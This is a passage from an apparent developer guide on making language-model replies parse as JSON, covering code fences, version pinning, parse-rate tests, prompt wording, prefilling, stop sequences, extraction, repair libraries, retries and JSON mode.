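Switching between these models in either direction can break programs. A program that removes code fences from GPT-4o's replies by searching for the opening backticks, and treats a missing fence as an error, will reject a valid bare reply from o1. The same switch would help a program that passes replies directly to a parser.

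The o1 default may not apply to every later model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in the API on November 17, 2026. A developer can test how either one formats its output in a few minutes by running the program's own prompts with and without an explicit ban on Markdown.

Style can also change without a new model name. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant's response style in both ChatGPT and the API. A March update to GPT-5.3 Instant was meant to reduce closing phrases such as "If you want…". In May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant's style in both ChatGPT and the API, aiming for fewer overly long replies and fewer bullet points. None of these announcements mentions code fences or parse rates, so developers can't tell from them whether a parser is at risk.

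In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a snapshot of o4-mini meant to improve the length of replies, but withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. If a short-lived update like this causes parsing errors, a developer investigating them might find that the version responsible has already been withdrawn.

### Fixed versions and parse-rate tests

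The simplest protection is to *pin* the model by requesting a specific snapshot by name. The alternative is to use an *alias*, a general name that the provider maps to a particular model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, requests for `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`. A longer name isn't necessarily a fixed version, so the developer should check that it refers to a single snapshot.

Pinning a model version lets the developer choose when the behaviour changes. A program pinned to the March version of GPT-4 would have avoided the new fences until its developer moved it to the June version. A program using an alias could have started receiving them on whatever day OpenAI pointed the alias to the June version.

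Pinning a model snapshot only postpones a change in default format, because providers eventually retire old snapshots. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months. Developers also have frequent reasons to switch to new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, 2026, just over three weeks before GPT-6.2, and pointed developers to a guide on prompting and migration.

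Before each switch, the developer should run a *parse-rate test*, which sends the same real requests to the old and new versions, with the same settings, and counts how many replies the program can parse. The count is worth taking both on the raw replies and after any clean-up code has run. In the LeetCode test, the raw score alone made GPT-4's code look worse than it was, but the cleaned score alone would have hidden the new fences.

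The test also needs enough requests to catch rare failures. If a model breaks the parser in a fraction p of its replies, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n requests is

    (1 − p)^n

Chen and colleagues needed only 50 problems because the change was so large. The same number would miss many smaller ones:

| Share of replies that fail | Chance that 50 requests show no failure | Requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
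|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 77.8% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

If a model adds a code fence to one reply in 200, a 50-request test would miss it more than three times out of four. The requests should also vary as much as the program's real ones do, because a model may add a preamble only to long answers or unusual questions. A tester who sent one easy request 600 times would learn little about those cases.

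Extra text rarely causes an error in CSV, so the developer should check the column names and the number of rows. Saving the raw replies and the exact model name helps with any format.

A test of a new model should use the program's complete request, because an update can disable a fix as well as change the default format. For instance, Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from newer Claude models, so a program that starts Claude's reply with an opening brace needs a different method before it can switch to one of them.

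## Asking for bare output: instructions and prefilled replies

A developer whose parser fails on a code fence will usually change the prompt first, because that takes little effort and works with any model. An instruction can make wrapper text much less likely, but the model can still produce it. Prefilling controls the start of the reply more firmly, because the developer writes the first characters and the model can't open with a preamble. Older Claude models accept prefills, but newer ones return an error.

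### A plain request for JSON

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave language models maths problems and required the answers as JSON. They used 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, and 5,000 from MATH, a harder collection covering seven subjects. They tested three small open models on both collections and OpenAI's GPT-4o on GSM8K only.

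Each reply had to be a JSON object with a "reasoning" field and an "answer" field. It counted as a success only if it parsed, had both fields and gave the right answer. A more forgiving parser also looked for the answer anywhere in the reply, which showed how often a model gave the right answer in the wrong format.

The plain prompt told the model to solve the problem step by step and respond with a JSON object with those two keys. It didn't mention code fences. The table shows the share of GSM8K replies that were both correct and parseable with this prompt and with three alternatives:

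| Model | Plain request | Rewritten prompt | JSON grammar, no system prompt | JSON grammar and maths prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 84.2% | 52.5% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 87.4% | 15.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 85.8% | 32.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 95.2% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4o and Gemma scored zero because they put their JSON inside a code fence every time. The forgiving parser found the right maths answer in 95.7% of GPT-4o's replies and 88.4% of Gemma's.

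Galeone and colleagues also report 0% for every model when they sent the problem without a system prompt, the part of a request that holds the developer's standing instructions. That result means little, because the researchers didn't ask for JSON in those requests.

### Naming the fault in the prompt

The rewritten prompts came from AloLab, a program that uses one language model to improve the instructions for another. On GSM8K, the target model answered 150 practice problems, and ordinary code checked each reply for valid JSON and a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looked for recurring failures and rewrote the prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab kept the prompt that scored best on 100 separate problems. Galeone and colleagues repeated the process five times for each model and averaged the test scores.

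The first rewrite of Gemma's prompt added the rule "Output ONLY a raw JSON object", banned Markdown, code blocks and extra text, and specifically told Gemma not to wrap the reply in a json fence. This raised Gemma's score on the validation problems from 0% to about 80%. A similar ban fixed GPT-4o. With the new prompts, at least 95.2% of GPT-4o's replies parsed on average, since a reply had to parse to count as a success.

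This is good evidence that mentioning code fences in the prompt helps, but much weaker evidence that developers need an automatic optimiser. Galeone and colleagues argue that nobody could have written the fix without watching the model's output. But Chen and colleagues had documented GPT-4 adding fences three years earlier, and a developer would have seen the problem in a single reply from Gemma. Galeone and colleagues didn't test a hand-written ban on fences, which is the comparison a developer would most want.

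Without any change to the prompt, a line of code that deletes the fences would probably have raised the baseline scores to about 88.4% for Gemma and 95.7% for GPT-4o, slightly above their scores with the rewritten prompts. Those figures are upper estimates, because the forgiving parser could accept answers that a plain fence stripper would miss. By comparison, five AloLab runs on GSM8K needed about 5,000 requests to the target model.

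Rewriting a prompt can also make the format worse. In one run with Qwen, a rewrite made almost every reply invalid JSON, and later rewrites didn't fix the problem. AloLab went back to the original prompt, which had the best validation score, so the run finished at 74.3%, the same as at the start. A developer who edits prompts by hand also needs to keep the old version and compare parse rates before replacing it.

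Scores depended heavily on the quality of the diagnosis. When Galeone and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, Llama's mean score fell from 84.2% to 61.0%. Two of the five Haiku runs found prompts about as good as Sonnet's best, but the other three ended below 50%. The failed replies gave Sonnet 4.5 most of what it needed, and hiding the target model's name and size from it lowered scores by only 0.7 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant.

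### When the payload itself breaks the parser

On MATH, the plain prompt scored 8.5% with Llama and 0% with both Gemma and Qwen. Gemma again fenced its replies, but Llama had trouble with backslashes, which stripping fences could not fix. The prompt suggested using LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics in which commands begin with a backslash. In a JSON string, a backslash introduces a special character, so a model has to write two backslashes to represent one.

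A missing second backslash can cause a loud or a silent failure:

| Text inside the JSON string | What a standard parser does |
|---|---|
| `\sqrt{3}` | Raises an error, because `\s` has no meaning in JSON |
| `\times` | Returns a tab followed by `imes` |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | Returns a form feed, an invisible control character, followed by `rac{1}{2}` |
| `\\frac{1}{2}` | Returns `\frac{1}{2}`, as intended |

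Galeone and colleagues give `\times` as an example of text the parser rejects, but `\t` is JSON's code for a tab, so a standard parser would accept it and corrupt the value. With the plain prompt, 47.4% of Llama's replies were valid JSON, but only 8.5% were also correct. This kind of corruption could explain some of the gap.

AloLab banned LaTeX from Llama's answer and asked for plain text, such as "3/4" for a fraction and "sqrt(5)" for a square root, instead of telling the model to double its backslashes. In the example that Galeone and colleagues print, this raised the share of valid JSON to 77.9% and the share that was also correct to 39.0%. When a format's special characters cause trouble, choosing a notation that avoids them is more dependable than asking the model to escape each one.

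Averaged over five runs, the rewritten prompts scored 40.0% with Llama, 40.2% with Gemma and 34.3% with Qwen. Qwen's average includes two runs that scored close to zero because the study's parser didn't recognise answers written as `\\boxed{}`. Two backslashes are correct in raw JSON but wrong if they remain after parsing. The paper doesn't make clear which happened, so the answer checker may be partly at fault. With the plain prompt, the forgiving parser recovered the right answer from 47.5% of Qwen's replies, so better parsing would have raised Qwen's score more than rewriting the prompt did on average.

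Even a perfect format instruction leaves errors in the values. Claude's rewritten prompts produced some replies in which the "reasoning" field contained the right answer but the "answer" field contained a different one. A separate judge model attributed 1.5% to 1.8% of the remaining failures to this mismatch.

### An unfair test of constrained decoding

The study's two other arms used constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a grammar. Their scores on GSM8K ranged from 15% to 52%, and replies took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as with no system prompt. With the rewritten prompts, the small models took 0.71 to 1.06 times as long. Galeone and colleagues conclude that prompt optimisation is more accurate and cheaper per request.

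The test doesn't show constrained decoding at its best. The paper describes a JSON grammar, apparently one that allowed any valid JSON and didn't require the two fields. One arm had no system prompt, and the other had a maths prompt without format instructions. If the grammar was general, nothing specified the field names, and a reply such as `{"result": 18}` counted as a failure despite being valid JSON.

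But Llama's 52.5% would be surprisingly high for a model guessing both names, so the grammar may have included them after all. In that case, the low scores need another explanation, such as wrong answers or replies that ran past the 512-token limit. Something certainly went wrong with Gemma, because 52.4% of its replies with the grammar alone were exact duplicates even though the problems were different.

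No arm combined a grammar with a prompt that clearly described the required object, as a developer sensibly would. The slow replies are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't separate time spent checking tokens from time spent generating longer replies.

### Very small models keep some of their fences

Telling a model not to use code fences can make them less common, but many replies may still contain them. Oliveira, the developer of the Android word game, found fences in most of the early replies from models running on the phone. After Oliveira added "No markdown, no code fences" to the prompt, about 20% to 30% of replies still had them. At that rate, a program that required bare JSON would fail about three times, on average, in a game session that needed a dozen replies.

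These are one developer's estimates from five days of work, and other things changed at the same time. Oliveira added the fence ban on the same day as replacing one of the models, Gemma 3 1B, with the smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The direction of the effect is believable, but the instruction may not account for all of it.

The ban also didn't address other format errors. When asked for Portuguese hints, a model would translate the JSON keys too, writing "dicas" instead of "hints". Oliveira added an instruction to keep the keys in English, but the program still needed a parser that inferred each field's role from the type of its value. That parser handled 15% to 20% of the successful replies from Qwen3 0.6B.

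Asking for fewer fields helped more than wording the request more firmly. Oliveira explains this by supposing that each field has an independent 85% chance of being right. An object with seven fields would then be entirely right 0.85⁷, or 32%, of the time, while one with two fields would be right 0.85², or 72%, of the time. The 85% is only illustrative, and real errors often occur together, but each field the program doesn't need still adds a chance of failure.

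### Examples, prohibitions and reasons

Model providers offer plenty of advice on how to phrase format instructions but few measurements to support it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do, for example by asking for flowing paragraphs instead of forbidding Markdown. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* similarly recommends examples of the desired style over prohibitions, although that advice concerns long-winded replies, not JSON.

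Yet to remove preambles, Anthropic suggests a prohibition, "Respond directly without preamble", followed by a list of openings to avoid, such as "Here is...". Galeone and colleagues' rewritten prompts also combined a positive request for raw JSON with a ban on fences, and they didn't test the two separately. Positive wording may well help, but there is no good reason to leave out an explicit ban when a model habitually adds a particular kind of wrapping. A ban doesn't always work, though, and some models in the LatentMD benchmark wrapped their answers despite an instruction not to.

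Examples can show a format more precisely than a description. Anthropic considers them one of the most reliable ways to control output format and recommends varied examples that resemble the real task. The sample outputs should have no code fences or greetings, because models copy a prompt's style as well as its content, as the base models in Lin and colleagues' experiment did.

Oliveira found that a concrete example worked better than a general rule when a model kept choosing words of the wrong length. "Count the letters carefully" had little effect, so Oliveira named a six-letter word in the prompt and said it would be rejected. Adding this example and putting the word "CRITICAL" before important rules cut length errors from 30–50% of replies to about 10–15%. Because Oliveira used both techniques, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

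Capital letters may be less useful with larger models. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 can overreact to forceful wording about tools, and recommends normal phrasing instead. It also advises explaining why a rule exists. For JSON, the obvious explanation is that a program will parse the reply, which also settles the ambiguity about who will read it. A prompt for the payload used earlier might say:

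Return one JSON object with the keys "city" and "country".
    A program will pass your entire reply to a JSON parser, so the
    first character must be { and the last character must be }.
    Do not add a code fence, an introduction or a closing remark.

These studies don't give a failure rate for the strongest models of late 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models tested are small. Anthropic considers its newer models reliable at matching complex schemas when told to, "especially if implemented with retries", but gives no figure. It still lists JSON output on reasoning tasks for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and JSON output alongside a developer's own tools for Claude Haiku 5.5, among its model differences.

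Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend stronger measures than prompt wording when a program depends on the output. Anthropic warns that invalid JSON and missing fields can occur "even with careful prompting". OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.5 to take schemas out of the prompt where possible and use its Structured Outputs feature, which enforces a schema during generation.

### How prefilling removes the preamble

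A chat request is a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. Normally the last message is the user's, and the model starts a new reply. To prefill a reply, the developer adds an assistant message to the end of the list containing only the beginning of the reply. The model continues from there as though it had written that text itself.

This works because each token depends on the ones before it. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens, the probability of a whole reply is

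    p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × ...

An instruction in the prompt can make "Here" an unlikely first token, but it usually doesn't rule it out. A prefill of `{` fixes the start of the reply, where the model's conversational habit is strongest, before generation begins. The model then predicts what follows an opening brace, which is most often a field name in quotation marks.

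Anthropic used to illustrate prefilling with a product description. When asked to extract the name, size, price and colours as JSON, Claude wrote a preamble, a fenced object, a list explaining the extracted details and an offer of further help. When its reply was prefilled with an opening brace, it returned only the rest of the object. The example does not measure how often prefilling works.

The API returns only the text that the model adds, so the program has to put the brace back. For the Oslo example, the returned string would be:

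    "city": "Oslo", "country": "Norway"}

Passing this to Python's `json.loads` raises "Extra data: line 1 column 7 (char 6)", because the parser reads "city" as a complete JSON string and then finds a colon. A closing remark after the JSON can also cause an "Extra data" error, so a developer who forgets the brace may look for the wrong fault.

The prefill must also match the top-level type the program expects. A program that needs a list should start the reply with `[`, because an opening brace forces the model to begin an object. A longer prefill can also include the first field name. Anthropic rejected prefills that ended with whitespace, and didn't support prefilling in extended thinking mode, in which Claude reasons before it answers.

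Prefilling controls only the start of the reply. The model can still produce invalid JSON or wrong values, and it can add an explanation or an offer of help after the final brace. Prefilling also makes it hard for the model to decline in prose. If the source text doesn't mention a price, a model that has already begun an object may invent one, so the prompt should specify what to write when a value is missing.

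### Ending the reply with a stop sequence

A *stop sequence* is a string that makes the API end generation as soon as the model produces it. The API omits the string from the returned text. Educative's *Output Format Control and Structured Outputs*, a course for developers, teaches using stop sequences with prefilling to get JSON that parses.

The combination turns the model's fence habit into an advantage. It works like this:

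1. The developer prefills the reply with an opening fence: three backticks and the word json, with no line break after them.
2. The developer sets three backticks as the stop sequence.
3. The model adds a line break, writes the object and starts to close the fence.
4. The API detects the closing backticks and ends the reply before the model can add a closing remark.

The returned string contains the object with a line break on either side. JSON allows this whitespace, so the program can parse the string without removing anything or putting a brace back.

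A closing brace would be a poor stop sequence, because it would end the reply at the first nested object. Three backticks are safer, but if a field contains Markdown with its own code block, the API will stop in the middle of that field and the parser will report an unfinished string. The length limit can also cut off the object before the model reaches the closing fence. The API's response includes the reason for stopping, which distinguishes that case from a normal stop.

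### Newer Claude models reject prefills

Anthropic stopped supporting prefilled replies with Claude Mythos Preview and the Claude 4.6 models. A request that ends with an assistant message now returns a 400 (invalid request) error. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* gives the error message, which begins "This model does not support assistant message prefill".

The change applies to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, among others, and Anthropic lists the same error for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older models still accept prefills. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, Claude Haiku 4.5 also accepts them when thinking is off, but Haiku 5.5 rejects them even then. Developers can still include assistant messages earlier in a conversation.

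Anthropic says it withdrew prefilling because its models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. For JSON, instructions only partly replace prefills, because a model may not follow an instruction to start with a brace, which a prefill guaranteed. Structured outputs give more control than a prefill did, but the developer has to define a schema that the feature supports.

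The recommended replacement depends on what the prefill was for:

| Purpose of the prefill | Anthropic's recommended replacement |
|---|---|
| Force JSON | Structured outputs |
| Choose one label from a list | Structured outputs, or a tool whose field allows only those labels |
| Remove a preamble | An instruction in the system prompt to answer directly |
| Continue an interrupted reply | A user message containing the end of the interrupted text |

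For JSON, Anthropic also suggests trying a plain instruction before using structured outputs. For preambles, it lists XML tags, structured outputs and tool calling as alternatives to an instruction, and advises developers to strip the occasional preamble that still appears. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports both prefills and structured outputs, so a developer can replace the prefill on that model and check the results before changing models.

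### What can break during the switch

The error appears immediately if a program sends requests directly to Anthropic's API. It can also affect Claude on other platforms. *Bedrock (Claude 4.6) 環境における pre-fill 廃止と代替手段の整理* (2026), a Japanese developer's account, describes code on Amazon's Bedrock service that worked with Sonnet 4.5 but failed with a 400 error after a switch to Sonnet 4.6.

Software between the program and the API can hide the error. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix in its framework for AI agents, which adds a user message to the end of a conversation that ends with an assistant message if the model doesn't support prefilling. The request is then valid, but Claude starts a new reply instead of continuing the prefill, and that reply can include a preamble or its own opening brace. A program that still puts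 a brace back would turn `{"city": "Oslo"}` into `{{"city": "Oslo"}`, which isn't valid JSON.

If a developer removes the prefilled fence but keeps three backticks as the stop sequence, a model that opens its own fence will trigger the stop sequence immediately. The program will then receive an empty string, or a preamble with no data after it. To avoid this, the developer has to remove the stop sequence along with the prefill.

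Newer Claude models may also return a *thinking block*, which holds the model's reasoning, before the text. Anthropic warns that code which reads the first block as the answer will break, and notes that Sonnet 5.5 has thinking on by default. Thinking also counts towards the limit on output tokens, so a model with a low limit can reach it before writing any text, as Anthropic notes for Haiku 5.5.

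Anthropic's change doesn't affect open-weight models that developers run themselves, because the developer controls all the tokens the model reads and can end them with an opening brace. For another company's hosted API, a single test request will usually show whether prefilling works. If it does, the reply continues from the supplied text; otherwise, the service returns an error or ignores the prefill and starts a new reply.

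## Extracting, repairing and retrying after the reply arrives

When instructions fail and the model doesn't accept a prefill, a program can still search the reply for the payload. This takes little compute and works with any model. However, the search can select the wrong part of the text and return valid JSON with the wrong contents.

### The usual procedure

The program tries the strictest method first and moves on only if it fails:

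1. Parse the whole reply.
2. Find a fenced block and parse its contents.
3. Scan for the first balanced object or array and parse that.
4. Repair small errors, such as an extra comma, and parse again.
5. Raise an error and save the raw reply.

Take this messy reply:

    Here is the JSON you asked for:

    ```json
    {"city": "Oslo", "comment": "Lovely :-}", "tags": ["port", "capital",]}
    ```

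    Let me know if you need anything else.

Step 1 fails at the letter H. Step 2 removes the preamble, fence and closing remark, but JSON doesn't allow the comma after "capital", so the parser rejects the object. Step 3 finds the same object and fails for the same reason. Step 4 deletes the comma, and the object parses.

The smiley shows why step 3 has to keep track of quoted strings. A scanner that simply counted braces would take the one in `:-}` for the end of the object. This Python function avoids the mistake:

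    def balanced(text, start):      # start: position of a { or [
        depth, in_string, escaped = 0, False, False
        for i in range(start, len(text)):
            c = text[i]
            if in_string:
                if escaped: escaped = False
                elif c == "\\": escaped = True
                elif c == '"': in_string = False
            elif c == '"': in_string = True
            elif c in "{[": depth += 1
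            elif c in "}]":
                depth -= 1
                if depth == 0: return text[start:i + 1]
        return None                 # the text ended too early

### Where extraction picks the wrong text

Each step can fail on an ordinary reply:

| Reply | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `{"city": {"name": "Oslo"}, "country": "Norway"}` | A pattern that stops at the first closing brace | `{"city": {"name": "Oslo"}`, which doesn't parse |
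| `In the form {city, country}: {"city": "Oslo", "country": "Norway"}` | Scanning from the first brace | `{city, country}`, which doesn't parse |
| `Example: {"city": "Paris", "country": "France"}` `Answer: {"city": "Oslo", "country": "Norway"}` | Taking the first valid object | Paris, with no error |
| An opening fence and an object, but no closing fence | A pattern that requires both fences | No match |

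ThaSha, who built a support-ticket classifier on GPT-4o, warns in *Parsing LLM Responses in DataWeave* that pattern matching can stop too early when objects are nested. The pattern printed there is safer than the warning suggests because it requires a closing fence after the brace, so the search continues past the inner braces. A pattern without that requirement does have the problem, and ThaSha switched to counting braces. The classifier handles 50,000 replies a day, and ThaSha reports that three to five crashes a day fell to none. But the new code catches parsing errors and sends failed replies to a separate queue, so a reply can still fail to parse without causing a crash.

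When a preamble contains braces, the program should try parsing from the next opening brace before it repairs anything. Otherwise, a lenient parser might turn `{city, country}` into an object with empty values.

The Paris example is harder because both objects fit the schema. *llm-json-repair*, a small Rust library documented on Docs.rs, takes the first balanced object or array. The extraction code in *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models guide an electron microscope, falls back on the last one. Taking the last object would correctly return Oslo here, but it would return the wrong object if the model added an example after its answer. A more cautious program checks every complete object against the schema and raises an error if two different ones pass.

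The Rust library also removes an opening fence that has no closing fence, but only at the very start of the text. If a preamble comes first, the library has to find the object by scanning for braces. Fence patterns can also fail when the payload contains its own code fences, as *LatentMD* found (see "Returning code and CSV").

### Repair can hide a truncated reply

A reply that reaches its length limit may stop in the middle of an object. Suppose a program asks for 50 cities and receives this:

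    [{"city": "Oslo", "population": 717000},
     {"city": "Lima", "population": 1009

A strict parser raises an error. A repair tool that adds the missing brackets returns a valid list of two cities, in which Lima, a city of about ten million people, has 1,009 inhabitants. Both objects have the right fields and types, so unless the schema requires 50 items, the list also passes a schema check and the program receives wrong data without an error.

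Extraction can cause the same problem even without any repair. The outer list never closes, so a scanner that moves on to the next opening bracket will find the complete object for Oslo and return it as the whole answer.

*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports how often truncated outputs needed repair in a study of models that list medical terms as JSON arrays. With a limit of 900 tokens, 2,233 of 11,691 outputs (19%) needed it. With larger limits, only 92 did. Nine outputs remained unparseable in each case, so a log of parse failures alone would have shown no difference.

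A safer repair keeps only the parts the model finished, which here means keeping Oslo and dropping Lima. *templar* (2026), a system that drafts templates for radiology reports, does this and records a failure if nothing usable remains. Even complete parts can be poor data. One list *templar* recovered had 1,719 entries but only six distinct values. The paper suggests that models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the limit.

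The program should check the API's stop reason before trying a repair. If the model ran out of tokens, the better fix is usually a higher limit or a smaller schema, as AI SDK's *Repair Malformed JSON with jsonrepair* recommends for severe truncation. Recording which replies needed repair also helps. A parser for the programming language OCaml labels each result "Successful" or "Repaired", so the rest of the program can treat the two differently.

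### Tolerant parsers

*json_repair*, a free Python library on PyPI, tries the standard parser first and applies its own rules only if that fails. It adds missing quotes, commas and brackets, and removes comments and stray prose. It can also fill a missing value with null or an empty string. If the text is too damaged to repair, its main function may return an empty string instead of raising an error, so the program has to check for that.

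The library's strict mode raises an error for problems such as duplicate keys or several top-level values. Another mode, still in beta, uses a schema to guide the repair. It can convert the text "1" to a number and drop fields that the schema forbids. Its "salvage" option also drops list items that it can't fix, so it could remove an item with the score "N/A" from a list that requires numeric scores.

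*GutenOCR* (2026), a study of models that read documents, passed outputs through the json_repair library before scoring them and gave the worst possible score to any that the library couldn't fix. A program with a strict parser could get worse results from the same models.

The Instructor library returns an empty result if all its extraction steps fail. It then triggers a validation error and, if the developer has enabled retries, sends the error to the model.

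BAML, a language for writing prompts, goes further with *schema-aligned parsing*, which uses the expected types to interpret the reply. If the schema calls for a list of cities and the model writes `{"city": "Oslo"}`, the parser can read the value as `["Oslo"]`. It also accepts keys without quotation marks. Boundary, the company behind BAML, justifies this with Postel's law, a software design rule that programs should be liberal in what they accept.

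In *Beating OpenAI's structured outputs on cost, accuracy and speed*, Gupta reports that BAML gave the best results for every model tested on the Berkeley function-calling benchmark. With BAML, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku came within 2% of GPT-4o with OpenAI's structured outputs. These figures come from BAML's maker and cover old models. BAML also replaced the JSON schema in the prompt with a shorter description, so the comparison doesn't show how much the parser contributed.

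### Response healing

Some services repair replies before the developer's program receives them. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one API, calls this *response healing*. According to its *Response Healing* documentation, the feature extracts JSON from fences and surrounding prose and fixes errors such as trailing commas. It works only when the request asks for JSON through an API setting and the reply arrives all at once. It can't repair replies cut off by the token limit.

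Atallah (2025), in *Response Healing*, published before-and-after rates from OpenRouter's own traffic to launch the feature. These are six of the 18 models:

| Model | Valid JSON before | Valid JSON after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.61% | 99.92% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 82.54% | 97.39% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 88.02% | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| Devstral 2512 | 96.59% | 99.99% | 99.6% |
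| Grok 4 Fast | 92.89% | 94.87% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.22% | 98.40% | 10.4% |

The announcement's headline figure is a reduction in errors of more than 80%, but the benefit varies widely. The published figures for all 18 models, weighted by number of requests, work out to about 64% fewer errors. That is still worthwhile, since the repair typically takes less than a millisecond. The figures cover only whether the JSON parses, and Atallah notes that healing doesn't fix missing fields or wrong types.

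### The arithmetic of retries

If each attempt fails with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is

    p^k

If each attempt fails independently with probability p = 0.25, three attempts all fail about 1.6% of the time (0.25³). The program stops at the first success, so it makes about 1.3 requests on average (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625).

Retries matter more when a task needs many calls in a row. If every call has to parse, a chain of 20 calls that each parse 99% of the time finishes 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time. The table shows how much one retry per call would help if failures were independent:

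| Calls that parse first time | Chain of 20, no retries | Chain of 20, one retry per call |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35.8% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | More than 99.99% |

But failures often aren't independent. Suppose half of a program's prompts never fail and the other half fail 50% of the time. The average failure rate is again 25%, but three attempts all fail 6.25% of the time, four times as often as they would if failures were independent. Retrying doesn't help at all if a quarter of the prompts fail every time, or if the model fences every reply.

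*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models produce random samples, found signs of this clustering. On its text and code tasks, 10.9% of calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed a retry, and the model averaged 1.406 attempts per valid sample. If failures at that rate were independent, the average would be about 1.12. The failures included refusals and out-of-range values as well as malformed text.

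Retries work best for occasional faults. *MDIA* (2026), a system for answering medical questions, received blank replies in 20 of 525 cases in its worst run. After its developers added retries for blank replies, along with other fixes, the count fell to 1 in 525. In STEMGym, by contrast, GPT-5 mini couldn't reliably produce the required JSON within 1,024 tokens, and every retry failed the same way.

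At a temperature of zero, the setting for the least random output, a retry is likely to repeat the fault. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) sends broken JSON back to the model in a separate correction request and raises the temperature from 0 to 0.2 so that repeated attempts can differ. The correction prompt lets the model skip items that look like gibberish, so this kind of repair can silently lose data too.

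### Sending the error back

A program can also change the request by adding the failed reply and the parser's error message. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each run had three steps, and the prompts included a schema and explicitly banned code fences. If a reply failed validation, the program returned the error to the model and allowed up to three more attempts.

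Claude Haiku 4.5 fenced all 475 of its first replies. After one error message, 240 of the second attempts were valid and 165 were still fenced. No later attempt had a fence, and 451 of the 475 cases eventually succeeded.

Verma didn't test retries without the error message, but Haiku was running at temperature zero, so they would almost certainly have produced more fences.

Stripping the fences would have worked about as well as the first retry, without another request. With the fence removed, 261 of Haiku's 475 first replies passed validation. Most of the others broke a length limit, but the parser's error message didn't include this because parsing had failed at the fence. All 24 cases that ran out of attempts ended with text that was too long, and in 23 of them the program had sent the model the length error only once. Verma therefore suggests removing the fence first and sending back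 any remaining error, but didn't test this.

Evidence on retrying after other kinds of error is mixed. In *PARSE*, Shrimal, Jain and colleagues (2025) report that specific feedback on missing fields, unsupported values and broken rules reduced extraction errors by 92% within the first retry, compared with just asking again. These Amazon researchers were testing their own system, which took about ten seconds longer per extraction on average. *ToolPRM* (2025) found only minor gains when models reviewed their own function calls, which suggests that an outside error message matters.

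*Failing to Explore* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about feedback. In its interactive tasks, models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the error, and silent retries worked better. But the program gave feedback only if errors persisted after silent retries, so feedback was used on the harder cases. And the errors were invalid moves in correctly formatted JSON, which may be harder to fix than a code fence.

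### When extraction is the better choice

Extraction is the obvious choice when the server can't enforce a format. It also suits a program that uses several providers, because their structured-output features differ. Verma notes that such a program can keep the schema in the prompt and validate every reply the same way. Validation is useful even with a format-enforcing API, because JSON Schema can't express some rules, such as a count that must match the length of a list.

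*ExtractBench* (2026) ran 210 extractions with complex schemas in the prompt and repeated them with the providers' structured-output modes. The share of valid results fell from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some of the schemas.

Extraction also lets the model reason in ordinary prose before giving the data. The prompt can ask for the final answer in a fenced block at the end, so the program can find it easily. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), which used Llama 3, similarly put every example answer in a json block and told the model to output only valid JSON. Together, these changes reduced unparseable replies from 16% to 2%.

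But extraction works only if the reply contains something usable. In *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of auction catalogues, larger models worked reasonably well with prompts alone, but the local models, which were compressed to run on modest hardware, produced valid JSON only with constrained decoding.

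## JSON mode and function calling

Extraction and retries deal with a reply after the model has written it. JSON mode and function calling are settings in the request, so the provider's server does most of the work. JSON mode restricts the whole reply to valid JSON. Function calling lets the model write prose too, but delivers the data in a separate field.

### What JSON mode promises

OpenAI introduced JSON mode on November 6, 2023, along with GPT-4 Turbo and a new version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The developer adds one setting to an ordinary request:

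    "response_format": {"type": "json_object"}

In OpenAI's newer Responses API, the same setting goes under `text.format`. A day after the launch, Mazur (2023), in *Experimenting with GPT-4 Turbo’s JSON mode*, quoted the original documentation, which described the model as "constrained to only generate strings that parse into valid JSON".

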